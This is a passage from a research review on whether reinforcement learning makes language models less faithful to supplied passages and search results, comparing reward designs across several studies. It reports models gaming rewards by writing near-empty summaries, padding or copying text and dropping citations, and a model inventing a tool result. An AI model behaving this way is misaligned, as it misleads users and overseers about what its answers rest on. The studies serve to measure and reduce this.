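Yin and colleagues conclude that thinking contributes more to the increase in hallucination than reinforcement learning does. But the model that thought first also learned nearly four times as much of the task, judging by its score. It may hallucinate more because it learned more thoroughly that calling a tool brings a reward. Comparing the two models at equal scores would distinguish between these explanations.

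Forgetting how to follow instructions does not explain the jump, since the model's score on IFEval, which tests instructions about form, fell only from 62.4 to 59.8 after training with thinking. An explicit instruction not to use any tool missing from the prompt lowered the rate with no tool only from 90.2% to 87.5%. In document work, developers rely on a similar instruction to use only the supplied text, which may also have little effect. Further training on pairs of honest and dishonest responses lowered the rate to 55.8%, but it also lowered the score on the training task from 0.45 to 0.34.

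The test differs from summarization because the user's request names a tool that isn't there, which can lead an agreeable model to pretend it used the tool. Before any reasoning training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct claimed to have used an address finder and gave a restaurant's address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". Requests for summaries rarely mention facts that the document lacks, so agreeableness is less likely to cause fabrication there.

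### Questions about a supplied passage

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, came closer to testing a grounded task. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems, one through GRPO with a reward for correct answers and the others through SFT on solutions that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had written with thinking on or off. They tested all the copies on tasks outside mathematics.

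Two of these tests are relevant to faithfulness. In CoQA, a model answers a series of questions about a passage, and in HaluEval, it tries to recognize hallucinated text. Huan and colleagues classify both as non-reasoning tasks, along with IFEval and MC-TACO, a test of common sense about time. Their four other tests outside mathematics require reasoning, for example about science questions or code.

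| Test | Before training | GRPO | SFT, thinking on | SFT, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 77.2 |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 | 66.1 |

Reinforcement learning (GRPO) on mathematics problems improved every score, including the score for answering questions about a passage. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same problems lowered all four non-reasoning scores, although it raised some scores on the other reasoning tests, including the one with science questions. The GRPO model's word choices also stayed closer to the base model's. When asked to write a resignation email, it ranked 14 words or word pieces differently from the base model, while a model trained by SFT ranked 158 differently.

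This is evidence against the simplest version of the erosion argument, in which rewarding correct mathematics directly damages a model's ability to use a text. It also suggests that imitation may be a cause of erosion in other models. DeepSeek-R1 learned much of its reasoning by imitating 600,000 written solutions, so it could have suffered harm similar to whatever SFT did to Qwen3-14B.

The size of the gain on CoQA is hard to trust, however. A modern model with 14 billion parameters should answer far more than 10% of simple questions about a passage. HaluEval questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score about 50%, yet every version scored lower and two scored below 4%. These scores suggest the models often failed to answer in the format required for grading. Reinforcement learning may have taught the model to give a clear final answer without improving its reading comprehension.

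This affects the study's measure of transfer to non-reasoning tasks, which is based on the average relative improvement on these four tests. CoQA's rise from 10.0 to 28.2 is a 182% improvement and makes up almost nine-tenths of the total. Without it, the remaining gains are small but positive.

CoQA also grades whether the answer is right, not whether the model added anything to it. Huan and colleagues did not have their models summarize documents, answer from retrieved passages or read passages that contradict what the models learned in training, and neither did Yao, Shi or Yin and their colleagues. So none of these experiments directly measures whether training on mathematics makes a model add unsupported claims to a summary.

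Most of the experiments used Qwen, and Huan and colleagues' favourable result might not hold for other model families. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) reports that RLVR eroded skills that models had already mastered, much more in Llama and Gemma than in Qwen.

Models that read images offer a parallel, with the picture as the source. In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on reasoning problems alone. Its score for marking out objects in a picture fell from 65.1 to 57.6, but its accuracy on questions about photographs taken by blind people rose from 50.8% to 62.5%. Its score for reading text in images hardly changed (39.5 before, 38.6 after). The effect of training on one test of reading may therefore not predict its effect on others.

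### When a loss of recall would affect a summary

A model answering a closed-book question has to retrieve a fact from its parameters, carry it through the chain of thought and assess whether its confidence is high enough to state it. When the model is given a passage, the fact is already in the prompt. A model that can no longer recall who founded a jazz group can still copy the name from an article about the group. Forgetting could even make summaries more faithful, since a model that no longer associates grow houses with cannabis cannot add the word "cannabis" to a summary of the Ashbourne item.

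Among DeepSeek's first models, R1 recalled more facts than V3 but did worse on Vectara's test of summaries, which shows that factual recall can improve while faithfulness to a source declines.

Of the faults that Yao and colleagues describe, endless repetition would usually produce no summary rather than an unfaithful one. A mismatch between thinking and answer is more worrying, because a model could list a document's contents correctly in its thinking and then write something else in its answer. Misplaced confidence would matter most when the document conflicts with what the model learned in training. A model that had become more confident in what it learned, but no more accurate, might replace the document's figure with one from its training.

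If reinforcement learning erodes faithfulness, it most likely does so by making models answer questions that the source doesn't answer. Suppose that 20% of users' questions have no answer in the supplied passages, and that training lowers the refusal rate on those from 30% to 8%, as it did for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on word problems. Invented answers then rise from 14.0% to 18.4% of all questions. Suppose also that after training the model misreads 5% of the answerable questions instead of 10%. Misreadings then fall from 8% to 4% of all questions, and the total error rate barely changes, from 22.0% to 22.4%. If only 10% of the questions had no answer, the total would fall from 16.0% to 13.7%.

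The same training could therefore make a model more faithful to complete documents and less faithful to fragments such as the two lines about *Weekly Idol*. A benchmark with only answerable questions would show the improvement but not the decline.

The training task could also affect the result, because mathematics problems give the model no practice in using passages. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compared three base models with versions trained with RLVR to search for answers. It measured how often each model attached a citation after the fact. Only one of the twelve comparisons showed a significant change, a rise of 3.0 percentage points.

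## Small models trained to answer questions about a passage

Nie and colleagues trained three small reasoning models on passages instead of mathematics. They rewarded the models for correct answers to 8,000 questions that came with supporting text, and checked before and after training whether the answers stayed within that text.

The training questions came from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, which require a model to combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. The tests used five datasets of questions about passages, including SQuAD, NewsQA and TriviaQA (this time with its texts attached). A larger model, Qwen3-32B, judged whether the passage supported each answer. Accuracy is an F1 score, which measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the reference answer.

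### The same reward in three models

With GRPO and an outcome-only reward, the three models moved in different directions:

| Model | Faithful answers before | Faithful answers after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2% | 77.3% | 44.9 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3% | 80.0% | 60.2 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1% | 81.8% | 69.3 | 69.9 |

The distilled 1.5B model became more faithful on all five datasets, and Qwen3-1.7B became less faithful on all five. Both changes are much larger than the variation between repeated runs, which was typically one or two points. Training with the same questions, algorithm and reward can therefore raise or lower faithfulness, depending on the model. The small drop for Qwen3-0.6B could be due to chance.

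The three models started far apart in faithfulness and finished between 77% and 82%. Training with this reward may have led them all to answer in a similar way, which was more faithful than how the weakest model answered before and less faithful than how the strongest did. Three models are too few to establish this, and all three are very small by current standards. A 7-billion-parameter model related to the 1.5B model was 20 points more faithful than it before any training, but Nie and colleagues did not train the larger model.

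The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. The 1.5B model's accuracy fell from 49.2 to 43.8 even on HotpotQA, which supplied some of the training questions. One possible reason is that accuracy is measured by F1, which extra words lower. In an example from the judge's instructions, the question is which of two magazines started first. The answer "Arthur's Magazine" has an F1 of 1, but the same answer followed by a 13-word explanation has an F1 of about 0.24, although the passage supports both. A model's accuracy score can therefore rise or fall just because its answers get shorter or longer.

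Some of Qwen3-1.7B's loss of faithfulness may come from responses that were cut off before reaching an answer, which presumably cannot count as faithful. Its responses averaged 1,805 tokens during GRPO training, close to the limit of 2,048. But cut-off responses should also have lowered accuracy, and accuracy instead rose slightly.

### Correct answers from unsupported reasoning

Nie and colleagues also checked the chains of thought. They gave Qwen3-32B the passage and one sentence of the chain at a time, and it labelled the sentence supported, unsupported or neutral. Neutral sentences, such as "Wait, I need to think", state no facts. A chain counted as faithful only if it contained no unsupported sentence. On NewsQA, before training, 67.4% of the 1.5B model's answers were faithful, but only 6.0% of its chains were. For Qwen3-1.7B, the figures were 92.0% and 28.4%.

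The chains score so low partly because they are long. When the 1.5B model answered correctly, about 21% of the sentences in its chain were unsupported. If unsupported sentences occurred independently at that rate, a 12-sentence chain would have only a 6% chance of containing none.

Many sentences in a chain also have little to do with the answer. To find the ones that matter, Nie and colleagues removed each sentence in turn and identified the one whose removal made the answer least predictable to the model. They then repeated the process for that sentence, working back to the passage. Even when only the sentences identified this way were counted, just 39.1% of the 1.5B model's chains had no unsupported sentences.

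During GRPO training, the faithfulness of the 1.5B model's answers on NewsQA rose to 74.3%, while its reasoning chains became less faithful. Nie and colleagues attribute the decline to a reward based only on the final answer. This explanation is consistent with how GRPO works, but longer reasoning chains could also have caused the decline.

Misreadings in the chain may not matter to a user who sees only the answer, unless they also lead to wrong answers later. To test whether they can, Nie and colleagues collected cases in which the answer was correct but the chain contained an unsupported sentence. GPT-5.2 read the passage and the marked chain, then wrote five new questions that the passage could answer but that invited the same mistake. Each small model tried each of its questions five times, and the question with the most errors from each set went into the test. The 1.5B model gave unfaithful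 answers to 59.5% of the selected questions, and Qwen3-1.7B to 48.8%.

Selecting the worst of five candidate questions exaggerates the danger. If a model failed each candidate question 40% of the time, the worst of the five would show failures on about 65% of tries. GPT-5.2 was also told to add distractors. Without a comparison set of equally tricky questions built from supported steps, the test can't show that the unsupported steps caused the errors.

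Outcome-only training raised the share of faithful answers to these questions from 40.5% to 52.9% for the 1.5B model and from 52.3% to 62.2% for Qwen3-1.7B, even though Qwen3-1.7B had become ten points less faithful on ordinary NewsQA questions. But the test consisted of questions that the untrained models had tended to fail, so almost any change to a model might have raised its score.

### Rewarding each supported sentence

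Nie and colleagues' remedy, which they call FaithRL, gives each sentence of the chain its own reward. Vectara's detector, HHEM, checks the sentence against the passage, and every token in the sentence receives the result:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the final answer is wrong} \\ -1 & \text{if the answer is right but the sentence is unsupported} \\ 1 - \text{penalties} & \text{if the answer is right and the sentence is supported} \end{cases}$$

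The penalties are for repetition. Suppose the model correctly answers that police found the plants in a warehouse near Ashbourne. A sentence in its chain that names the warehouse scores 1, and a sentence about neighbours complaining of a smell scores −1.

The method also resamples when HHEM finds an unsupported sentence. The program cuts the chain just before that sentence and has the model continue again from there. If the original version ends in a wrong answer with a reward of −1 and the new version gets a reward of 1, the rewards for their shared beginning average 0, so the training signal falls on the two endings. The new version got a higher reward than the original 83% of the time for the 1.5B model and 66% of the time for Qwen3-1.7B.

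The table shows the percentage of faithful answers after each kind of training, including a version with Qwen3-8B as the detector.

| Training | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 | 81.3 | 90.1 |
| GRPO, outcome-only reward | 77.3 | 80.0 | 81.8 |
| Sentence rewards and resampling, HHEM | 79.8 | 83.5 | 91.5 |
| Sentence rewards and resampling, Qwen3-8B | 76.4 | 76.1 | 83.4 |

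With HHEM, the method produced the most faithful answers in all three models and also raised accuracy, to 62.3, 65.1 and 73.7. In the chains behind the 1.5B model's correct answers on NewsQA, the share of unsupported sentences fell from 21.0% to 7.5%. A change in chain length cannot explain this drop, because the measure is a rate per sentence.

With Qwen3-8B as the detector, most of the benefit disappeared, and the two smallest models did worse than with an outcome-only reward. The remedy therefore depends heavily on its detector, and HHEM can raise many false alarms when it scores single claims. When Nie and colleagues checked HHEM against human labels on 200 responses, it had 86% precision and 83% recall.

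Resampling mattered as much as the detector. Without it, 67.2% of the 1.5B model's answers were faithful, about the same as before training and ten points lower than with an outcome-only reward. Rewarding supported sentences was not enough to make this model's answers more faithful.

### Whether reinforcement learning or its reward is responsible

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, had proposed an earlier reward for supported reasoning, called FSPO. It adds the average support of the $N$ sentences in the chain to the reward for the answer:

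$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j$$

Here $s_j$ is 1 if the evidence implies sentence $j$, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 otherwise. FSPO also reverses the training signal for contradicted sentences in good outputs and supported sentences in bad ones.

Nie and colleagues trained their three models with FSPO on the same questions. Qwen3-1.7B gave faithful answers 90.2% of the time, almost exactly as often as before training, whereas the outcome-only reward had lowered its rate to 81.8%. When they had the model imitate its own correct responses, its faithfulness rose slightly, to 91.1%. This simple procedure did nearly as well as their full method. So neither reinforcement learning nor selecting for correct answers caused the loss by itself.

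The 1.5B model's answers, however, were faithful 69.5% of the time with FSPO, eight points less than with the outcome-only reward. A reward for support can therefore prevent a loss of faithfulness in one model but miss a gain that the outcome-only reward produces in another.

Another gap in FSPO is that it doesn't count unsupported additions as errors if they contradict nothing. The formula scores them 0 and gives them the same training signal as the whole output. If a good output included the invented complaint about a smell, training would still reinforce the complaint.

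Li and Ng's own results are mostly about factuality. They trained models on 2,000 questions with Wikipedia passages and 8,000 mathematics problems. With FSPO, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval, where it had to pick the correct answer from two, and from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Neither test measures whether a model adds information that isn't in the passage.

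Li and Ng also compared released models and concluded that reasoning training greatly increases hallucination. But some of the reasoning models they tested scored far below chance on HaluEval, including a distilled 7B model at 11.6%. This may be because the models often failed to give a usable answer, which may also explain Huan and colleagues' scores on that test. Several of the reasoning models were also only distilled, rather than trained with reinforcement learning.

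Gui and colleagues published a different method, also called FaithRL, in the same month as Nie and colleagues. They trained two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on MuSiQue, a dataset that includes questions whose passages lack a necessary fact. The correct response to those questions is "I don't know". They count every wrong answer except "I don't know" as a hallucination, so their hallucination rate measures wrong answers rather than claims the passage doesn't support.

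Their reward depends on how well the model did before training. If it gave correct responses at a rate $x_0$ and wrong answers at a rate $y_0$, a correct response now earns $y_0$, a needless refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $x_0$. When a question has an answer, a guess with probability $p$ of being right is worthwhile only if

$$p\,y_0 - (1-p)\,x_0 > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{x_0}{x_0+y_0}$$

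Before training, Qwen2.5-7B gave correct responses to 59.2% of the MuSiQue questions and wrong answers to 16.3%. At those rates, it should guess only when it has at least a 78% chance of being right. With the usual reward of 1 or 0, guessing has a higher expected reward than refusing, even when the guess is unlikely to be right.

Gui and colleagues also had Llama-3.3-70B check whether each reasoning step used the evidence that the question required. Their method and the others treat these steps differently:

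| Reward | Supported step, right answer | Unsupported step, right answer | Supported step, wrong answer | Unsupported step, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | Reinforce | Reinforce | Penalize | Penalize |
| FSPO | Reinforce | Penalize only if contradictory | Reinforce | Penalize |
| FaithRL, Nie and colleagues | Reinforce | Penalize | Penalize | Penalize |
| FaithRL, Gui and colleagues | Reinforce | Ignore | Ignore | Penalize |

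Across three datasets, Gui and colleagues' method reduced Qwen2.5-7B's rate of wrong answers from 16.2% to 7.3%, while GRPO with an outcome-only reward reduced it to 14.4%. Most of the advantage over GRPO came from the new reward for the final response, which lowered the rate to 8.8% without checking steps. FSPO raised the rate to 18.3%, so checking for support does not always help.

When the training data included unanswerable questions, the outcome-only reward also taught the models to refuse them. On MuSiQue's unanswerable questions, wrong answers fell from 33.4% to 9.5% for Llama and from 12.8% to 7.1% for Qwen. Shi and colleagues had found the opposite after training on solvable problems alone, so the choice of training questions can reverse the effect of an outcome-only reward on how often models invent answers.

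Under the outcome-only reward, the share of supported steps in Qwen's reasoning hardly changed, so the decline that Nie and colleagues saw in a 1.5B model did not recur in this larger one. Under Gui and colleagues' reward, the share rose from 51.4% to 82.5%. But they seem to have used the same judge for training and measurement, so the model may partly have learned to write steps that this judge scores as supported. Nie and colleagues trained with HHEM and graded with Qwen3-32B, which reduces this risk. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for step-by-step reasoning about a supplied text, also uses different models for reward and grading.

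### Passages that contradict what the model remembers

Nie and Gui and their colleagues tested models on short answers, which leave little room for additions. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, also tested longer outputs, including summaries. Their method, CANOE, rewards models for using the passage even when it is wrong.

The 10,000 training questions come from facts in Wikidata, a public database, and GPT-4o wrote the passages. For half of the questions, the passage gives a similar but false answer in place of the true one. If a passage states that Super Mario comes from Canada, for example, the model earns the reward for "Canada", not "Japan". The model therefore can't earn the reward on these questions by recalling the true answer.

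The model writes a chain of thought, a long answer in full sentences and a short answer. It gets one point if the short answer exactly matches the correct one and another for using the right format. It gets a third point if it can find the correct short answer when the long answer replaces the passage. Si and colleagues call this use of two kinds of answer Dual-GRPO.

The table shows the percentage of outputs in which MiniCheck, a detector, found no unsupported statement, before and after training.

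| Model | News summaries | Simplified texts | Long answers to questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 64.2 → 74.4 | 77.1 → 84.4 | 58.5 → 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.4 → 72.4 | 57.8 → 86.1 | 61.2 → 65.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2 → 75.7 | 82.3 → 91.1 | 63.4 → 68.4 |

All nine scores improved, although the training included no summarization or simplification. This is the strongest evidence here that reinforcement learning with rewards a program can check need not make summaries less faithful. MiniCheck makes mistakes, and shorter outputs have fewer chances to fail, but three doctoral students who compared 90 outputs from Llama before and after training also judged the trained model more faithful.

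Llama's average score on the three tasks rose from 66.6 before training to 74.6 with the full method, but only to 69.7 when Si and colleagues replaced the altered passages with true ones. Supervised fine-tuning on the same 10,000 questions lowered the scores of both Llama and Qwen2.5-7B on all three tasks. Huan and colleagues had likewise found that supervised fine-tuning did more damage than reinforcement learning.

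Following a passage altered to contradict common knowledge is a different skill from summarizing one without adding unsupported claims. DeepSeek-R1 gave the answer in altered passages 68.4% of the time, compared with 49.5% for DeepSeek-V3. But slightly fewer of R1's news summaries (80.3% against 82.8%) passed MiniCheck, which tests whether the source supports a claim.

### Outputs that are supported but useless

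A model can avoid unsupported claims by writing almost nothing. Si and colleagues saw this when they used ordinary GRPO on their questions with a reward only for short answers. Llama's exact matches on short-answer tests rose from 36.3% to 60.5%, but it stopped writing proper long answers. Its entire summary of an article about a struggling comedy club was "Comedy clubs". GPT-4o's average rating of its longer outputs fell from 64.3 to 23.5. Si and colleagues did not report a faithfulness score for this version because such fragments make the score meaningless.

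Nie and colleagues encountered the opposite problem, where the model padded its reasoning with safe sentences. When asked which of two films had the director who was born earlier, the 1.5B model repeatedly stated who directed each film but never compared the directors' birth dates, which were both in the passage.

Their penalties target this padding. A program matches each supported sentence with the most similar earlier one. If the similarity exceeds 0.9, the later sentence loses 0.2 of its reward. The loss grows by 0.2 each time the model returns to the same earlier sentence, so the fifth restatement earns nothing. A second penalty applies when the chain repeats too many exact phrases. Without it, the 1.5B model's share of faithful answers fell from 79.8% to 74.1%.

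Other researchers have seen models exploit similar rewards. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a paper from Meta, reports that a model gave less detailed or less relevant answers when rewarded directly with an automatic fact-checker's score. Chen and colleagues trained medical agents with a gated reward that favours correct answers with faithful evidence. They had to limit retrieval to stop an agent from attaching many citations to a claim in the hope that one would fit.

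Copying is the hardest shortcut to rule out, because a sentence copied from the passage is always faithful to it. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) describes training Qwen3.5-9B to write long answers with a reward for supported sentences. The model learned to copy the passages and almost stopped writing its own sentences, and common defences led it to other shortcuts. The proposed method rewards only sentences that are informative, supported by the passage and written by the model itself. In one example, an answer contains a copied sentence, an empty one and one that meets all three conditions. Ordinary GRPO reinforces all three sentences, while the new method reinforces only the last and penalizes the other two.

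## Search agents rewarded only for the right answer

Unlike the small models in the previous experiments, which received a passage with every question, a search agent has to find its own sources. It writes a query, reads the results, and repeats until it is ready to answer. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen and colleagues trained a medical search agent by rewarding it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of its claims that were uncited or unsupported by their citation rose from 16.5% to 31.8%.

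### An agent that chooses its own evidence

Unlike a summarizer, which is given its source, a search agent controls both what it retrieves and how it uses the results. This gives it more ways to produce an answer that only looks well supported. It can run one search, ignore the results, and answer from memory. It can search less, so that there is less text to contradict its answer. It can also base its queries on an answer it has already chosen and collect texts that agree.

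An outcome-only reward does nothing to discourage this when the agent remembers the answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, worked out the consequence for GRPO. Suppose the model makes $n$ attempts at a question, and a share $p$ of them retrieve a text containing the answer. The advantages of those attempts add up to

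$$\frac{n\,p\,(1-p)}{\sigma}\,\Delta$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards and $\Delta$ is the accuracy of the attempts that found the evidence minus the accuracy of those that did not.

Suppose four of eight attempts find the evidence, and three of those four are correct. If only one of the other four is correct, the attempts that found the evidence have a total advantage of +2, so training favours them. If three of the other four are correct from memory, the total is 0. If all four are, the total is about −1.5, and training pushes against the attempts that found the evidence.

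The danger therefore depends on how much the model already knows. According to *Search-G1* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model could answer 14% of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, without searching. Before any reinforcement learning, the medical agent got 57.9% of its questions right when Chen and colleagues blanked out its search results. Most of those questions were multiple-choice, so some of the right answers were guesses, but medical exams still seem to give a model far more chances to answer from memory.

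### The medical agent before and after training

Chen and colleagues built their agent from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It could search clinical guidelines and drug labels, a database of medical facts, and research paper abstracts. It then wrote an evidence summary, in which each claim was supposed to cite a numbered search result, and a final answer.

The researchers first fine-tuned the agent on 38,000 examples written by larger models. They kept an example only if its answer was correct and a detector found its evidence summary well supported. They then applied GRPO with different rewards on another 12,000 questions. Later, they repeated the main comparison with a 14-billion-parameter model.

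| Model and training | Accuracy | Claims uncited or unsupported | Overlap with physicians' claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, SFT only | 69.6% | 16.5% | 65.1 |
| 7B, outcome-only reward | 74.6% | 31.8% | 58.7 |
| 7B, gated reward | 75.1% | 4.7% | 82.6 |
| 14B, SFT only | 73.5% | 15.2% | 66.8 |
| 14B, outcome-only reward | 77.8% | 30.5% | 59.5 |
| 14B, gated reward | 78.4% | 4.3% | 85.1 |

The accuracy column is an average over four medical tests. The other two columns use 800 questions from those tests, for which three physicians listed the claims a well-supported answer should make. The last column is an F1 score for how well the agent's claims match the physicians'. Under the outcome-only reward, the larger model lost about as much faithfulness as the smaller one, but both are Qwen2.5 models trained on the same data.

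One question was which drugs to give a man with newly diagnosed diabetes who had already had a heart attack. The agent trained with the outcome-only reward ran one search, found a guideline and recommended the right drugs. Of the three claims in its evidence summary, only the one taken from the guideline had any support. Another was the mistaken 38% reduction in cardiovascular events; the trial reported that figure only for cardiovascular deaths. The third, about kidney function, was close to the wording of the drug's label, but the agent had never retrieved the label. The agent trained with the gated reward ran three searches, found both the trial and the label, and cited them.

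To test whether the agents relied on their evidence, Chen and colleagues replaced the search results with results for a different question, or blanked them out, and measured accuracy again:

| Training | Results for another question | Results blanked out |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 61.3% | 57.9% |
| Outcome-only reward | 69.4% | 67.8% |
| Gated reward | 58.5% | 54.6% |

With no evidence available, the agent trained with the outcome-only reward beat the SFT agent by about ten points, twice its lead under normal conditions. So the training seems to have improved the agent's answers from memory more than its use of documents, as the proposed mechanism predicts.

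Chen and colleagues also report that accuracy fell from its normal level by 5 points for the agent with the outcome-only reward and by 17 points for the agent with the gated one. These drops are less certain because the normal accuracies probably do not come from the same 800 questions. They match the averages over the four full tests to the second decimal. Comparisons within each column of the table avoid this problem.

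A developer who looked only at an average score could easily have missed the decline. Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 rate the agents from 0 to 5 on five qualities. Outcome-only training raised the average rating from 3.42 to 3.65 because correctness, relevance and consistency improved, but the rating for factual support fell from 3.25 to 2.82.

### Withholding credit from unsupported answers

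The gated reward gives no credit for a correct answer unless every claim in the evidence summary has support:

$$R = g\,r_{\text{acc}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{valid}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{faith}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{concise}}$$

Here $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $r_{\text{valid}}$ is the share of searches that return relevant text. The conciseness term $r_{\text{concise}}$ is $-T/8$ for $T$ searches, with a minimum of −1. A detector scores each claim from 0 to 1 against the search results it cites. If every claim scores above 0.7, the gate $g$ is 1 and $r_{\text{faith}}$ is the average score. If any claim scores lower or has no citation, $g$ is 0 and $r_{\text{faith}}$ is −0.5.

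Suppose one agent runs three relevant searches, writes claims that all score 0.9, and answers correctly. Its reward is 1 + 0.2 + 0.45 − 0.04 = 1.61. A second agent runs one relevant search and answers correctly, but leaves one claim without a citation. Its reward is 0 + 0.2 − 0.25 − 0.01 = −0.06. The table also includes a wrong answer with well-supported claims, and shows the reward each output would get if the gate were always open.

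| Output | Outcome-only reward | Gated reward | Gate always open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, every claim supported | 1 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Correct, one claim uncited | 1 | −0.06 | 0.94 |
| Wrong, every claim supported | 0 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

With the gate, a well-supported wrong answer gets a higher reward than a correct answer with one unsupported claim. The agent trained this way was still as accurate as the one trained only for accuracy.

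The gate and the support term together prevented most of the uncited or unsupported claims. With the gate always open, the share of such claims rose from 4.7% to 12.8%. With the support term removed as well, it rose to 28.5%, nearly as high as with the outcome-only reward. Removing the penalty for extra searches raised it only to 5.8%. Doubling the weight on support raised the overlap with the physicians' claims to 86.2 but lowered accuracy by about a point, as the agent began to hedge.

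### What the medical test counts as fabrication

Chen and colleagues define the fabrication rate as the share of claims that are uncited or unsupported, but this can include claims that are faithful to what the agent read. An accurate report of a search result counts as fabricated if the agent omits the citation. A claim that combines facts from two cited documents also counts, because the judge accepts a claim only if a single document supports it.

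Missing citations could explain much of the increase. An agent trained with an outcome-only reward can stop citing without penalty, and Chen and colleagues do not report how many of each agent's fabricated claims lacked a citation. Across all the models they tested, 72% to 98% of claims had a citation. If the agent trained with the outcome-only reward was at the bottom of that range, missing citations would make up 28 of its 31.8 percentage points. This makes the swapped search results and the lower overlap with the physicians' claims important, because neither result depends on citations.

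GPT-5.5 judged whether each cited document supported its claim. Two physicians checked 300 cited claims and agreed with GPT-5.5 on 91.3% of them. Half of the claims came from the agent trained with the outcome-only reward and half from the agent trained with the gated reward. When a claim needed a small medical inference, the physicians were more lenient than GPT-5.5.

The fabrication rates the physicians found for the two agents, 29.9% and 5.2%, are suspiciously close to the automatic ones. They should differ from the rates for the full test, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose extra claims that GPT-5.5 had flagged and left out uncited claims. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of claims out of 150.

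The physicians also did not check the SFT agent. In a separate blind rating of 200 outputs, they gave the gated agent 4.32 out of 5 for its use of evidence and the outcome-only agent 2.87, but Chen and colleagues again report no rating for the SFT agent. The finding that outcome-only training doubled the fabrication rate therefore relies on language models' judgments. With a second judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the increase was nearly the same, from 17.2% to 32.5%.

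The SFT agent was also unusually careful to begin with, because it was trained on examples selected for good support. Some of the later decline could be the model reverting to its earlier behavior. That is unlikely to explain all of it, because the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a fabrication rate of 17.7% when given search results in its prompt, far below 31.8%.

The low rate under the gated reward needs a different caution, because that agent was trained on nearly the same rule that the test applies. Both the reward and the test require each claim to follow from a document it cites, though they use different models. The outcome-only reward didn't include this rule, so the similarity between the gated reward and the test can't explain why the agent trained with the outcome-only reward got worse.

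### Whether the agent's thoughts use what it retrieved

Another way to study search agents is to check the steps between their searches. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, a study led by Amazon Web Services researchers, scored three links in an agent's work:

- from thought to search: whether the query follows from the reasoning before it
- from retrieved text to thought: whether the next piece of reasoning uses the text
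- from thought to answer: whether the last piece of reasoning contains the answer

Only the middle link concerns faithfulness to a source. The other two concern whether the agent's reasoning is consistent with its actions.

The study tested released versions of three agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and DeSA, all trained with rewards based on the final answer. The table shows the share of cases that passed at each link on Natural Questions, and its last column shows the share that passed at the middle link on HotpotQA. A language model judged the first two links, and a program checked the third by looking for the answer's words in the final thought.

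| Agent | Accuracy | Thought to search | Text to thought | Thought to answer | Text to thought, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, 7B | 0.480 | 0.935 | 0.685 | 0.808 | 0.564 |
| Search-R1, 7B, with format reward | 0.488 | 0.906 | 0.241 | 0.032 | 0.236 |
| ReSearch, 7B, from base model | 0.396 | 0.869 | 0.707 | 0.877 | 0.586 |
| ReSearch, 7B, from instruct model | 0.415 | 0.808 | 0.692 | 0.742 | 0.567 |
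| DeSA, 3B | 0.375 | 0.705 | 0.182 | 0.452 | 0.081 |
| DeSA, 7B | 0.468 | 0.627 | 0.255 | 0.575 | 0.160 |

Even the best agents failed to use the retrieved text in about three cases out of ten on Natural Questions and four out of ten on HotpotQA. For example, when asked about Louisa Goldman's husband, Search-R1 wrote that there was no information about him, although the retrieved text named her and Samuel Sachs as a banker's parents.

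The version of Search-R1 trained with an extra reward for correct formatting scored only 0.241 on the middle link, although it was slightly more accurate than the version without that reward, which scored 0.685. Xu and colleagues found that, in its outputs, it often went from one set of results to the next search without discussing the results. It also tended to keep searching until it reached the limit and had to answer.

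This is a failure to comment on the documents, which is different from misreporting them. Under its instructions, the judge checks only whether the reasoning "considers" the retrieved text, so an agent that answers from a passage without mentioning it fails. That seems to have happened often. A similar model trained by reinforcement learning without a search tool answered 29.7% of Natural Questions correctly, compared with 48.8% for this version of Search-R1, so many of Search-R1's correct answers must have come from the documents. A low score on this link is weak evidence that an agent's answers are unfaithful.

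The scores also cannot show whether reinforcement learning made the agents worse, because the study did not score the Qwen models they started from. If Search-R1's starting model had scored 0.5 on the middle link with the same search tool, training would have improved that score, whereas a starting score of 0.9 would mean training had lowered it.

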